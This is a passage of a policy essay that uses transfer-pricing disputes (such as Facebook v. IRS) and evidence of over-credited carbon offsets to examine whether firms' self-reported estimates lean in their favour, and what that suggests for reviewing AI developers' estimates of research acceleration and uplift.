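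$$\text{tax} = 0.1(p - 60) + 0.3(100 - p) = 24 - 0.2p$$

Each dollar added to the internal price saves the group 20 cents. In an ordinary sale the buyer would resist a higher price, but here the buyer and the seller have the same owner.

### Where the arm's-length standard came from

In 1928, the US Congress let the tax authorities reallocate income between related businesses to prevent evasion, but did not specify how to work out the right amount. Regulations issued in 1935 set the standard of "an uncontrolled taxpayer dealing at arm's length with another uncontrolled taxpayer", as Judge Cary Douglas Pugh recounted in the U.S. Tax Court's *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025).

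The League of Nations took a similar approach in a 1933 draft convention, which treated the parts of a group as independent businesses. The idea survives in Article 9 of the model tax treaty published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. If related companies deal on terms that independent companies would not have agreed, a country may tax its company on the profit that company would have made on independent terms. The other country should then reduce its own tax on that profit, so that the group does not pay twice.

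By 1986, Congress had concluded that comparisons with deals between unrelated firms often failed for patents, brands and other intangible property, because such firms rarely sell each other anything similar. It added a rule that the payment for such property must be "commensurate with the income" it produces. This lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) consider what the property actually earned.

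### Five ways to estimate one price

Tax authorities accept several methods, which differ in the outside data they use. The table applies the five main ones to the coffee machine, again with invented inputs.

| Method | Evidence from unrelated firms | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable uncontrolled price | An independent shop pays $85 for the same machine | Use that price | $85 |
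| Resale price | Independent distributors keep 30% of the customer's price | 120 − 36 | $84 |
| Cost plus | Independent manufacturers add 35% to their costs | 60 × 1.35 | $81 |
| Comparable profits | Independent distributors earn 5% of sales after all costs | 120 − 20 − 6 | $94 |
| Profit split | Similar partners give the manufacturer 75% of joint profit | 60 + 0.75 × 40 | $90 |

The first method is the most direct, but it needs a nearly identical sale. Groups often use comparable profits instead, because they can find published accounts for firms that do roughly similar work. A profit split suits cases where both sides contribute something unusual, but the group may have to use its own data if no similar partnership exists.

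All five methods estimate the same unobservable price. In this example, the high-tax country would tax between $6 and $19 per machine, depending on the method. A group has to justify its method as the most reliable one available, so it can't just choose the answer it likes, but deciding which method is most reliable is itself a judgement.

### Two defensible sets of comparables

Even after everyone agrees on a method, someone has to choose the comparable companies. Suppose the selling subsidiary has sales of $100 million, and a search finds nine independent distributors with profit margins of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11%. The group reasonably leaves out the two most profitable because they own well-known brands. The tax authority, also reasonably, leaves out the two least profitable because they had just lost large customers.

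Under American rules, the IRS usually accepts any result in the interquartile range, roughly the middle half of the comparables. If the reported profit falls outside the range, the IRS ordinarily adjusts it to the median.

| | Group's seven firms | Tax authority's seven firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit margins | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8% | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11% |
| Accepted range | 2% to 6% | 4% to 9% |
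| Median | 4% | 6% |

Using its own set of seven firms, the group could report any profit from $2 million to $6 million. Reporting $2 million rather than $6 million would save it $800,000 in tax, at 20 cents per dollar moved, and an auditor who accepted that set would find nothing wrong. Under the other set, $2 million is too low, and the authority would raise it to $6 million. The group has an incentive to report the lowest figure but doesn't have to, since a cautious group could report $4 million, which is acceptable under both sets.

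### How governments police the estimates

Companies prepare documentation that explains the method, the comparables and the result. In the United States, the documentation protects them from penalties but not from the tax itself. The IRS can charge a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax once its adjustment exceeds the lesser of $5 million and 10% of the company's gross receipts, and the rate doubles for larger errors. A company can avoid the penalty if it chose and applied its method reasonably, had the documents ready when it filed its return, and hands them over within 30 days of a request.

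This protection changes the gamble. Let $T$ be the tax a company saves with an aggressive estimate, and $q$ the chance that the authority reverses the whole saving. Ignoring interest and legal costs, the average gain is:

$$\text{undocumented: } (1 - q)T - 0.2qT \qquad\qquad \text{documented: } (1 - q)T$$

Without documentation, the estimate loses money on average once $q$ exceeds about 83%, but with documentation it makes money on average at any $q$ below 100%. Like SB 53's good-faith exemption, the documentation rule spares honest companies that turn out to be wrong. But because the penalty applies only to unreasonable estimates, it does little to discourage companies from choosing reasonable estimates that favour them.

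If the IRS audits a company and adjusts its transfer prices, the company usually has to prove the IRS wrong. A court will set aside the adjustment only if the company shows that it was arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. A company can avoid this dispute by negotiating an advance pricing agreement, which settles the pricing method before the transactions take place. The agreement typically covers at least five years, and two governments can sign it to prevent double taxation. Negotiations often take several years, and the IRS completed about 150 agreements a year in 2023 and 2024, few for a country with thousands of multinationals.

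### Facebook's sale to its Irish subsidiary

In September 2010, Facebook and its Irish subsidiary agreed to share the cost of developing the company's technology. The subsidiary would own the results everywhere except the United States and Canada. It also had to pay for what Facebook had already built, including its technology, its relationships with users and advertisers, and its trademarks. No unrelated firm had ever bought anything like this. Facebook, with help from the accounting firm Ernst & Young, valued these assets at $6.3 billion.

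The IRS valued the same rights at $13.88 billion in 2016, raised its estimate to $21.15 billion a month before the trial, and asked for $19.945 billion after the trial. In May 2025, Judge Pugh estimated about $7.79 billion, leaving the exact calculation for later.

The judge used a version of what the regulations call the income method. In simplified form:

$$\text{payment} = PV(\text{profits under the deal}) - PV(\text{subsidiary's earnings without it})$$

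Here $PV$ is present value, which counts a dollar of future profit as worth less than a dollar today. The second term covers what the subsidiary could have earned by licensing the technology and selling adverts, without paying to develop anything. The outcome of the dispute depended on three inputs.

| Input | Facebook at trial | IRS | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 2013 revenue | $8.1 billion | $10 billion | $8.1 billion |
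| Discount rate for the deal | 19.36% | 14.44% | 17.7% |
| Subsidiary's return for selling adverts | 21.3% of revenue | Costs plus 8% | Costs plus 13.9% |

Facebook's finance staff had forecast about $8.1 billion in revenue for 2013. Mark Zuckerberg thought the company should aim higher and told them to plan for $10 billion, although nobody knew which product would bring in the extra $1.9 billion. The plan also included almost no costs for earning the extra revenue, so nearly all of it counted as profit. The IRS had a reasonable argument for using the larger figure, since it came from a business plan that Facebook had shown to its board and to investors, and Facebook had told the IRS in 2013 that this was "the most likely scenario to occur". But the witnesses convinced the judge that the $10 billion was an aspiration. Goldman Sachs, which was considering an investment in late 2010, had privately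 cut the 2013 forecast to under $6.8 billion. Actual revenue that year was $7.9 billion.

The discount rate reflects the risk that the profits will not arrive. A profit of $1 billion in ten years is worth about $260 million today at the IRS's rate, $196 million at the court's and $170 million at Facebook's. The experts built their rates from a standard formula:

$$\text{discount rate} = 3.55\% + \beta \times 6.7\%$$

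The first number is the return on safe government bonds, and 6.7% is the extra return that investors expect from shares. The disputed part is $\beta$ (beta), which measures how strongly an investment moves with the market. Facebook was not yet a public company, so the experts had to estimate its beta from other firms and from studies of private investments. Averaging two experts' estimates gave a beta of about 2 and a rate of 16.95%. Facebook's main expert had proposed 18.49%. The judge settled on 17.7%, which was close to the midpoint of those two rates (17.72%) and was the rate in Facebook's original tax documentation.

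For the third input, the IRS's expert, Scott Newlon, had studied five advertising and marketing companies, which earned a median of 13.9% on top of their costs. He then rejected that figure in favour of 8%, taken from contracts between Facebook's own subsidiaries. The court went back to 13.9%. But that median depended heavily on which companies were included. The interquartile range, which for five firms runs from the second value to the fourth, was 6.8% to 14.2%. Leaving out the most profitable company would have lowered the median to about 10.4% without falsifying any data.

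Facebook's main valuation expert, Sanjay Unni, first estimated a total of $8.6 billion. He lowered it to $8.0 billion in a rebuttal report and to about $5.9 billion at trial. Some changes responded to new evidence, but the judge found no support in the record for abandoning the original method. Newlon, by contrast, refused to adjust to the evidence. The judge concluded that both had "transparently advocated a position".

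Facebook's original estimate was about 19% below the court's, while the IRS's final estimate was more than two and a half times the court's. Each side erred in its own favour, but the IRS erred by much more. The court's figure is also only an estimate, and the judge admitted to not understanding in detail how the model that produced it worked.

The judge's decision set the method and the main inputs, but Facebook and the IRS still reached figures $450 million apart. In August 2025, Facebook calculated $7.79 billion under the ruling and the IRS calculated $8.24 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Facebook, IRS Remain at Loggerheads in Transfer Pricing Dispute* (2025).

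American rules also let the IRS revisit a payment based on actual profits if the ratio of the buyer's return to its investment turns out to be above 1.5 or below two-thirds. The IRS has used this power against Meta, as Facebook is now called, for 2017 to 2019. Law360's *Meta Says IRS Seeks 'Do-Over' Of Facebook Case* reports Meta's objection that the court has already valued the same property. In September 2026, Meta was fighting a tax bill of nearly $16 billion, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*.

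### Coca-Cola and Medtronic

Coca-Cola's dispute concerns the profits of foreign affiliates that make its drink concentrate. A 1996 settlement gave them 10% of sales and half of the remaining profit, as Bloomberg Government's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?* explains. For seven affiliates, the IRS later replaced this formula with a comparison to independent bottlers. In 2020 the Tax Court upheld the transfer of about $9 billion of income to the US parent for 2007 to 2009. Coca-Cola has paid $6 billion in tax and interest and could owe another $14 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026).

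An appeals court heard the case on June 25, 2026, and had apparently not ruled by early December. Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change-up* reports Coca-Cola's argument that it had relied on the formula for years and that the IRS still applies it to eleven other affiliates. The government replied that the settlement promised protection only from penalties after 1995.

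The courts have not yet agreed on a method for pricing licences between Medtronic, a medical-device maker, and an affiliate in 2005 and 2006. The Tax Court first found that Medtronic owed $26.7 million for one year and had overpaid by $12.4 million for the other, according to KPMG's *Eighth Circuit* (2025). An appeals court rejected that decision in 2018. In September 2025 it rejected the Tax Court's second decision, along with the method Medtronic preferred. EY (2025) reports that the Tax Court must now determine whether adjustments can make the IRS's comparable-profits method reliable.

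### Evidence from many prices at once

Tax authorities choose which companies to audit, so court cases cannot show how companies in general behave. Economists have instead looked for patterns across large numbers of prices.

*Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Bernard, Jensen and Schott, 2006) uses customs records of American exports from 1993 to 2000, which identify sales to related buyers. It compares what the same firm charged related and unrelated customers for the same product, sent to the same country by the same means of transport in the same month. On average, unrelated customers paid 43% more. The gap was wider when the destination had a lower tax rate, where a low price to an affiliate would move profit into that country. It was also wider when the destination had higher import tariffs, which a low declared price would reduce.

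Most of the 43% probably has nothing to do with tax. Each one-point reduction in the tax rate was associated with a gap only about 0.6% wider, so even a ten-point difference accounts for only a small part of the total. Related buyers may purchase simpler versions of a product, and a firm has less reason to charge its own subsidiary a large markup. The gap was much smaller for commodities than for specialised goods, which is more telling because a company has more freedom to choose a price when outsiders have no market price to compare it with.

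In *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door*, Davies, Martin, Parenti and Toubal (2018) separated commercial reasons for price differences from tax reasons. They compared the export prices French firms charged related and unrelated buyers in 1999, accounting for how firms normally vary prices between markets. They found a large effect in tax havens but no evidence of tax avoidance through export prices elsewhere. Most of the lost revenue came from 450 firms exporting to ten havens, and the total loss was about 1% of the corporate tax that France collected.

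These two studies cover only physical goods, but the biggest disputes concern intangible property. Broader studies look at reported profits instead. *Multinationals' Profit Response to Tax Differentials* (Heckemeyer and Overesch, 2017) combined earlier estimates and found that a subsidiary's reported profit falls by about 0.8% when its tax disadvantage grows by one percentage point. It concluded that transfer prices and licences account for more of this effect than internal loans do. These studies can't identify which prices are wrong, but they make it hard to believe that the errors are honest ones that cancel out.

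Stricter rules do not necessarily fix this. *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022) studies a Chilean reform that introduced standard transfer-pricing regulations and reporting requirements. It uses tax and customs records to compare changes at affected multinationals with changes at other firms. The reform did not reduce payments to affiliates in lower-tax countries or significantly increase the tax that multinationals paid. Tax advisers said in interviews that demand for their services had risen sharply. They also described a common way of planning around the new rules, and the researchers then found signs of it in the data.

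Chile adopted the kind of rules that international bodies recommend, and the clearest result was more work for consultants. But one country's reform can't prove that documentation is useless, since a better-staffed tax authority might have made better use of the same reports.

### How far the defence goes

Defenders of the system can point out that the French results clear most of the firms in the study. A company that sells ordinary goods between two countries with similar tax rates has little to gain from a false price, and can often find good comparables. Tax authorities also make biased estimates. Before the Facebook decision, courts had rejected very large IRS increases in similar cases involving Veritas and Amazon. Presuming that every company cheats would punish many honest ones and give too much weight to the government's inflated figures.

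This is a good argument against presuming bad faith. It is weaker evidence that estimates are reliable when a lot depends on them, because most of the French losses came from firms selling into places where a low price saved the most tax. Some countries avoid part of the problem by fixing the return on routine activities or dividing profit with a formula.

### What carries over to AI

The tax record suggests that estimates need the most scrutiny when the firm has a lot to gain from a favourable figure and the comparables are weak. An estimate of AI research acceleration close to a threshold fits that description well. Estimates of uplift are less worrying in this respect, because an uplift trial has its own comparison group.

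Frontier developers have few peers, and those peers also use AI in their research, so a rival's speed cannot serve as an arm's-length comparison for research without AI. That leaves the developer's own past pace, which is a little like the contracts between Facebook's subsidiaries that the IRS tried to use. In both cases, the figures are real, but they come from the company whose estimate is in question and describe circumstances different from those being estimated.

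American tax rules generally treat forecasts that a company prepared for its business as more reliable than those it prepared for its tax return. A reviewer of an AI developer's risk report could similarly ask for the plans the developer used to buy computing power, hire researchers and schedule new models. If those plans are based on research soon going twice as fast, the developer needs a good explanation for why its risk report predicts little change. However, reviewers shouldn't take such plans literally, because executives sometimes set targets to motivate staff, as with Zuckerberg's $10 billion target.

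The burden of proof also differs between American tax law and SB 53. Facebook had to show that the IRS's original adjustment was unreasonable, whereas California would generally have to show that a developer's statement was false or misleading. A developer that had to defend its estimate would have more reason to keep good evidence. But the burden matters only if someone with authority proposes a different number, and no AI regulator currently does this for research acceleration.

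Taxes also involve two governments with opposed interests. A country loses revenue if a group reports too little profit there, so it has a reason to investigate, and the other country has a reason to object if the first claims too much. No particular government loses money when a developer's estimate of AI research acceleration is too low. METR can disagree with Anthropic, but it gains nothing from a higher number. That probably makes it more accurate than the IRS was about Facebook, but also less persistent. METR also cannot compel witnesses to testify or ask a judge to choose between its estimate and the company's.

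Economists needed records of thousands of prices to show that firms set transfer prices in their own favour. AI developers have published only a handful of acceleration estimates, and these use different definitions, so a similar statistical test would detect little bias even if every estimate were too low.

Delay also does less harm in tax disputes. If the IRS wins a dispute over a 2010 sale years later, it can still collect the missing tax with interest. A regulator that won a dispute in 2041 over a model released in 2026 could fine the developer, but people would have been using the model without the required safeguards for fifteen years.

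## Do firms' estimates lean in their favour? The record of emissions baselines

When a multinational reports too little profit, the government loses tax and so has a reason to object, but carbon markets have no such opponent. A project that cuts greenhouse gas emissions earns one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, and sells the credits to companies or governments that use them to offset their own emissions. The project's developer usually estimates the baseline, which is the emissions that would have occurred without the project.

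### How a credit is calculated

In principle, the credits equal the reduction in emissions, which Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, write as:

$$\text{reduction} = B - (P + L)$$

Here $B$ is the baseline, meaning emissions without the project, and $P$ is the project's actual emissions. $L$ is leakage, the emissions that the project pushes elsewhere, as when loggers move to the next forest. In an invented example, a project with a baseline of 100,000 tonnes, actual emissions of 60,000 and leakage of 5,000 earns 35,000 credits. If the developer can justify a baseline of 120,000 tonnes, the project earns 55,000 credits, so a baseline 20% higher brings in 57% more credits. Nobody can show by measurement that the higher baseline is wrong, because the project went ahead.

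The buyer gains too, because a company that needs 10,000 credits to meet a legal limit can use inflated ones as easily as real ones, and generous baselines make credits cheaper by increasing the supply. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Cynthia Giles, a former adviser to the US Environmental Protection Agency, extends this argument to the auditors and registries, which also benefit when projects issue more credits. People outside the deal lose, because total emissions go up when a buyer emits a tonne against a reduction that never happened.

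Additionality is the condition that an emissions cut would not have happened without the payment for it. If investors would have built a wind farm anyway, the true baseline includes it, and none of its credits represent a reduction. Over-crediting means issuing more credits than the true reduction justifies, usually because the baseline is too high. AI developers also gain from a high baseline, since it lowers a model's estimated uplift.

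### Testing whether a project needed the money

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the Kyoto Protocol, became the world's largest credit programme. It let projects in developing countries sell credits to countries with emissions targets and to companies those countries regulated. Each project had to pass tests of additionality, which Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) examined for the European Commission in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*

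A developer had to show that it had considered the CDM before going ahead with a project. In the early years, only 36% of the projects that sought credits retroactively provided such evidence, and some reportedly backdated documents. From August 2008, developers had to notify the authorities within 180 days of starting a project. That largely dealt with backdating, but a developer that knew about the credits and didn't need them could still notify the authorities on time.

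Most developers used an investment analysis to try to prove that their project needed the credits. They showed that its yearly rate of return without credits fell below a benchmark. Nearly all Chinese wind projects used a government benchmark of 8%. Most reported a return of 6% to 7% without credits and 8% to 10% with them, and many of the returns with credits were at 8% or barely above it. The rules didn't require developers to report the return with credits, but it helped them argue that the project depended on the credits.

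Developers may have abandoned projects that could not reach 8% even with credits, which would innocently explain part of this pattern. But Cames and colleagues also found that the developers of about 70 projects with returns of 4% to 6% had assumed prices as high as €17 per credit to reach 8%. At €10, the median assumption across all registered projects, many of the Chinese projects would have missed the benchmark. That median was close to analysts' forecasts, so developers as a group did not exaggerate prices. The high assumptions were disproportionately made for projects that could not reach the benchmark without them. An auditor looking at one project could easily have accepted €17 as an optimistic forecast.

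Developers could instead describe barriers that credits helped them overcome, such as a lack of access to technology, but validators often struggled to verify these. Many projects also had to show that their technology was not already common practice. It counted as common if more than three similar plants used it and they made up over 20% of comparable plants. The count left out other CDM projects, so if every new wind farm in a country joined the CDM, wind power could supply more than half of the market without counting as common practice.

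Documentation improved. In a 2014 sample, over 80% of projects using investment analysis published detailed inputs, compared with fewer than half in 2007. Readers could now repeat most of the calculations, but they still couldn't tell whether a developer had given its bank different figures, as some admitted doing. Cames and colleagues concluded that the CDM's overall performance had not improved, mainly because wind, hydropower and other projects of doubtful additionality had become a larger share of the total.

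### The validators

Before a project could register, a private validator hired and paid by the developer had to approve it. Schneider and Mohr (2010), in *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, tracked 915 projects that validators had approved. The CDM's Executive Board registered 36% without changes, required corrections to 57% and rejected 7%. Failure to demonstrate additionality was the main problem. By May 2010, the board had temporarily suspended four validators, including one that had given a positive opinion despite its own doubts about additionality.

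Schneider and Mohr also found possible causes other than payment by the developer: unclear rules, poorly qualified staff, and guidance that the board sometimes issued only after a validator had finished its work. But the penalties for leniency were weak. Under the board's new monitoring system, a validator could wrongly approve the additionality of 60% of its projects before triggering a spot check.

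A similar dispute continues over Verra, the largest registry for credits that companies buy voluntarily. Giles and Coglianese found that 64% of Verra's certified auditors had worked on problematic projects, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025). Verra's *Beyond the headlines* objects that the researchers deliberately picked 95 projects with overstated credits out of 2,485. Verra has a point about the percentage. If 4% of projects were bad and auditors missed all of them, an auditor that had checked 25 projects at random would have a 64% chance of having approved at least one. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often auditors fail, though it does make it hard to blame the bad approvals on a few rogue firms. The 95 projects also include only those whose overstated credits had already been caught.

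### What later evaluations found

Cames and colleagues estimated that 85% of the CDM projects they covered had a low likelihood that their emissions reductions were both additional and not overstated. Those projects accounted for 73% of the potential supply of credits from 2013 to 2020. Only 2% of projects, with 7% of the supply, had a high likelihood. The researchers judged types of project from the rules, the economics and samples of project documents, and did not measure each project's effect. Wind and hydropower made up over three-quarters of the projects, and credits usually added too little to their income to affect whether they were built.

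IETA (2017), a trade association for emissions markets, replied that the CDM had steadily improved and that its benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings. Cames and colleagues also acknowledged benefits, such as bringing new technology to developing countries. But when a buyer uses a credit to justify emitting another tonne, such benefits don't make up for a reduction of less than a tonne.

In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) used data on over 1,000 Indian wind farms to identify credited farms that would very likely have been built without carbon credits. They looked for farms with credits that were better investments than farms companies had built without them. If a company was willing to build without credits in a less windy place, farther from an electrical substation, someone would very likely have built on the better site too. At least 52% of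 the approved credits went to farms identified this way. The method identifies only the obvious cases, so the true share could be higher. A company might occasionally have built a poor wind farm for reasons missing from the data, but that would have to happen often to explain a result this large.

LSE, where some of the researchers worked, extended an earlier version of this result to the whole CDM and suggested that the programme may have added 6.1 billion tonnes of emissions. That figure deserves less confidence, because it depends on other projects being like Indian wind farms and exceeds the 3.3 billion credits that Probst and colleagues say the CDM and a sister programme had together issued.

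Probst and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These projects had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of the total from the main programmes. They estimated that about 16% of these credits represented real emissions reductions and the other 812 million did not.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real | What researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Wind farms with and without CDM support |
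| Forest management in the US | No significant reduction | Similar land outside the programme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Published research and a randomised trial |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride | 16% | Waste gas without the incentive to make more |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Similar forest outside the projects |
| Destroying HFC-23 | 68% | Waste gas without the incentive to make more |

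The overall figure could be too low because the review treats "no significant reduction" as zero, although a small study can miss a real effect. It could also be too high because the review leaves out some causes of over-crediting, such as later fires that release the carbon stored in a protected forest. Several of the review's authors, including West and Schneider, also wrote studies that it combines, so it is not a fully independent check on them. A few projects achieved more than their credits claimed, but the vast majority achieved less. If developers had made only honest errors that cancelled out, the average would be much closer to 100%.

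The risk of over-crediting cookstove projects depends on how stove use is measured. In a randomised trial in India, 96 of 187 households received an efficient stove, but their firewood use did not fall significantly relative to that of the other households. About 40% of the households with a new stove kept using their old one. Most crediting methods rely partly on surveys, in which people may give the answers they think the developer wants. The method that meters stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of over-crediting. METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's staff survey on AI research acceleration. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to metering is usage logs. But meters and logs record only actual use, so someone still has to estimate the baseline.

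### Choosing a favourable forecast

Forest projects earn credits by preventing deforestation that would otherwise have happened. The project developer typically forecasts that deforestation from past rates in a nearby reference area and keeps the forecast for about ten years. The forecast can depend heavily on which area and years the developer uses. In the Brazilian Amazon, some projects based their forecasts on the high rates before 2004. The government then cut deforestation sharply, so these projects could claim credit for trees that public policy had saved.

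In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the baselines for projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia and three African countries. For each project, they combined several unprotected areas into a "synthetic control", weighted so that its deforestation before the project matched the project area's. Deforestation in the synthetic control after the project started became the new baseline. Unlike the developer's forecast, this baseline reflected later changes in factors such as crop prices and government policy.

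Six of 26 project sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their synthetic controls. Developers of the 18 projects with enough public information had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that only 5.5 million of these, or about 6%, would represent real reductions. By November 2021, buyers had used 14.6 million credits from these projects, about 2.7 times the estimated real reduction.

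West and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the high baselines: poor foresight, rules that kept forecasts fixed while conditions changed, and deliberate inflation. The results therefore don't prove that developers cheated. The same amount of carbon reaches the atmosphere in all three cases, though a developer's good faith matters in court. Developers also had some choice over other inputs. In a sample of 12 projects, their estimates of carbon per hectare of forest were 23% to 30% higher than the values in scientific literature.

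### The dispute over the forest study

*Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023) called for the study to be retracted or heavily revised. Mitchard works at the mapping company Space Intelligence, and the co-authors include a scientist from Conservation International and a member of a Verra advisory group. Some of them may have an interest in the outcome, but their criticisms are specific enough to check.

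One criticism concerns the comparison areas. West and colleagues compared a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with four other places, three of which were mostly savanna. The project had been set up to stop a logging concession from becoming active, but none of the comparison areas had one. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the method, the outcome reversed for seven sites. By Mitchard and colleagues' stricter tests, 24 of 30 synthetic controls did not match their projects' earlier deforestation well enough to use.

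They also argued that errors in satellite data make successful projects look ineffective. Let $R_d$ be the share of real deforestation that the satellite data detect, and $R_f$ the share of standing forest that the data wrongly mark as cleared. If both rates are the same inside and outside the project, then:

$$\text{measured difference} = (R_d - R_f) \times \text{true difference}$$

With published error rates for wet tropical forests, 0.83 and 0.002, a project that saved 1,000 hectares would appear to have saved 828. With rates from a study of drier African forests, 0.19 and 0.08, it would appear to have saved only 110. Mitchard and colleagues suggest that the African projects could therefore have saved considerably more forest than their developers had forecast. That seems implausible, which makes the larger correction look doubtful for these projects. The smaller correction is more plausible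 but isn't large enough to justify the credits.

Mitchard and colleagues identified calculation errors, including a comparison with forecast credits instead of the smaller number issued. Correcting the errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%, which they accept is "still far from 100%".

Mitchard and colleagues point out that the project areas lost 0.21% of their forest each year, compared with 0.47% for forests across the six countries. This could mean that the projects worked, or that developers chose land nobody was about to clear. To tell which, we would need to know how much forest the areas would have lost without the projects, which is the baseline in dispute.

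Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, a separate team, offer a better test than either side's argument. They compared small patches of forest inside and outside projects, rather than building one synthetic control for each site. For the 26 projects that both teams studied, Probst and colleagues put the share of real credits at 10.5% using West's results and 18.5% using Guizar-Coutiño's. The teams agreed only moderately about which projects did best (a correlation of 0.4), and the average across Guizar-Coutiño's full sample was much higher, at 42%. The share for any single project is therefore very uncertain, but both teams found that developers had claimed far too much overall. Verra also disputed West's study, and in November 2023 it published a method under which it would manage baseline setting itself, according to Third World Network.

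### Making more gas in order to destroy it

A developer can also raise a baseline by changing what it does. HFC-23 is a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste when they make a refrigerant. A plant can earn credits by destroying the gas instead of releasing it, and its baseline is the amount it would have released. If the plant makes more waste gas, the baseline rises.

These projects easily pass the additionality test, because destroying HFC-23 costs money and earns nothing except credits. But the credits can be worth much more than the destruction costs. Lambert Schneider told Scientific American (*Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*) that a plant gets "thousands of credits for every tonne destroyed". Suppose a plant normally makes 100 tonnes of the gas and earns 10,000 credits for each tonne it destroys. If it raises production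 to 150 tonnes and destroys all of it, it earns 1.5 million credits instead of 1 million, and the extra 500,000 are for gas it would not have made without the scheme.

*Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* (Schneider and Kollmuss, 2015) found this pattern at Russian plants in Joint Implementation, the CDM's sister programme for countries with their own emissions targets. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reported that in 2011, three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and increased their waste gas to unprecedented levels. Waste from the projects involving sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another very powerful greenhouse gas, reached up to 85 times the standard values that international climate scientists had published.

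The timing is the best evidence here, because output jumped just when the plants could earn more credits by making more waste. Conversely, two HFC-23 plants in the CDM produced less waste gas when they could not claim credits. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for both patterns. The CDM's board later tightened its method for HFC-23, but most plants stopped issuing credits before applying the new version.

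An inspector at one of the Russian plants could have confirmed that the gas existed and that the plant destroyed it, but this would not have shown how much gas the plant would have made without credits. The same problem arises with the hypothetical AI developer that releases a weaker model first to raise its baseline.

Governments can change a baseline too. Schneider and Mohr describe a controversy over whether some governments cut their support for wind power because credits would partly replace it. After such a cut, a wind farm might need credits that it would not have needed before.

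### Joining where the average is flattering

California lets companies under its emissions cap use credits from forest owners who store more carbon. To limit the owners' discretion, the programme compares each forest with a standard baseline, the average carbon for its forest type and region. An owner cannot inflate that average but can still choose whether to join.

In this invented region, half the land is dry forest that holds 60 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre, and half is wet forest that holds 140. The standard baseline is therefore 100 tonnes per acre, which is right on average. The table shows one acre from each of four owners.

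| Owner | Carbon without programme | Carbon with programme | True gain | Credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry forest, changes nothing | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry forest, lets trees grow | 60 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Wet forest, changes nothing | 140 | 140 | 0 | 40 |
| Wet forest, lets trees grow | 140 | 150 | 10 | 50 |

The owners of dry forest have no reason to join, because even the one who would store 20 extra tonnes would remain below the average. Both owners of wet forest join and collect 90 credits for a true gain of 10 tonnes. Eight out of nine credits therefore represent no real gain, even though the regulator used the correct average and nobody misreported anything.

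*Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and Hamman, 2022) looked for this effect by comparing projects with forests that resembled them more closely than the regional average did. It estimated that the programme had issued 30 million excess credits, or 29% of those analysed (90% confidence interval 20% to 38%). The excess credits were worth about $410 million.

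Other research points to the same cause. Stapp and colleagues studied 90 projects and found no significant evidence of additional carbon storage over the first five years. The owners had already been cutting fewer trees than average for decades before they joined, so many could earn credits without changing what they did.

Selection can also make honest estimates lean in one direction. Suppose developers' forecasts are too high as often as they are too low. Investors expect more credits from projects with high forecasts and are more likely to fund them, while many projects with low forecasts never start. The average baseline among the projects that go ahead will then be too high, even though the original errors were balanced.

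### Rebuilding a baseline for AI

Researchers could check the forest projects years later because satellites had recorded forests everywhere, including places nobody was paying to protect, and because many projects had published their baselines. Researchers could build a rival estimate without the developers' permission.

The closest equivalent for a model's uplift would be an archive of the model, the test tasks, the scoring rules and each participant's results, along with results from similar people who had only the baseline tools. Parts of such an archive are public for some models. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights and test it again later, but only the developer can restore a closed model it has retired. Developers also have good reason to withhold weapons-related tasks. The comparison group is harder to recreate than the model, because no record of novices'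 laboratory skills in 2021 compares with the satellite record of forests. People recruited now may have learned from AI, which would make the baseline too high and the estimated uplift too low.

Research acceleration doesn't even have untreated sites for comparison, because all the frontier developers use AI. Outsiders can use OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss to estimate how fast one part of its research has moved, but this is like measuring deforestation only inside the project. A developer could create some untreated sites by having randomly chosen teams work without its newest model for a few months. Those teams would still benefit from discoveries that other teams made with AI, so the comparison would understate the effect on the whole company.

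A rebuilt AI baseline would also have to be more accurate than the rebuilt forest baselines. The two forest teams' estimates for the same projects differed by a factor of almost two, but this hardly mattered because developers had claimed at least five times too much. A disagreement that large about a research speed-up could determine whether a model is judged to cross a threshold.

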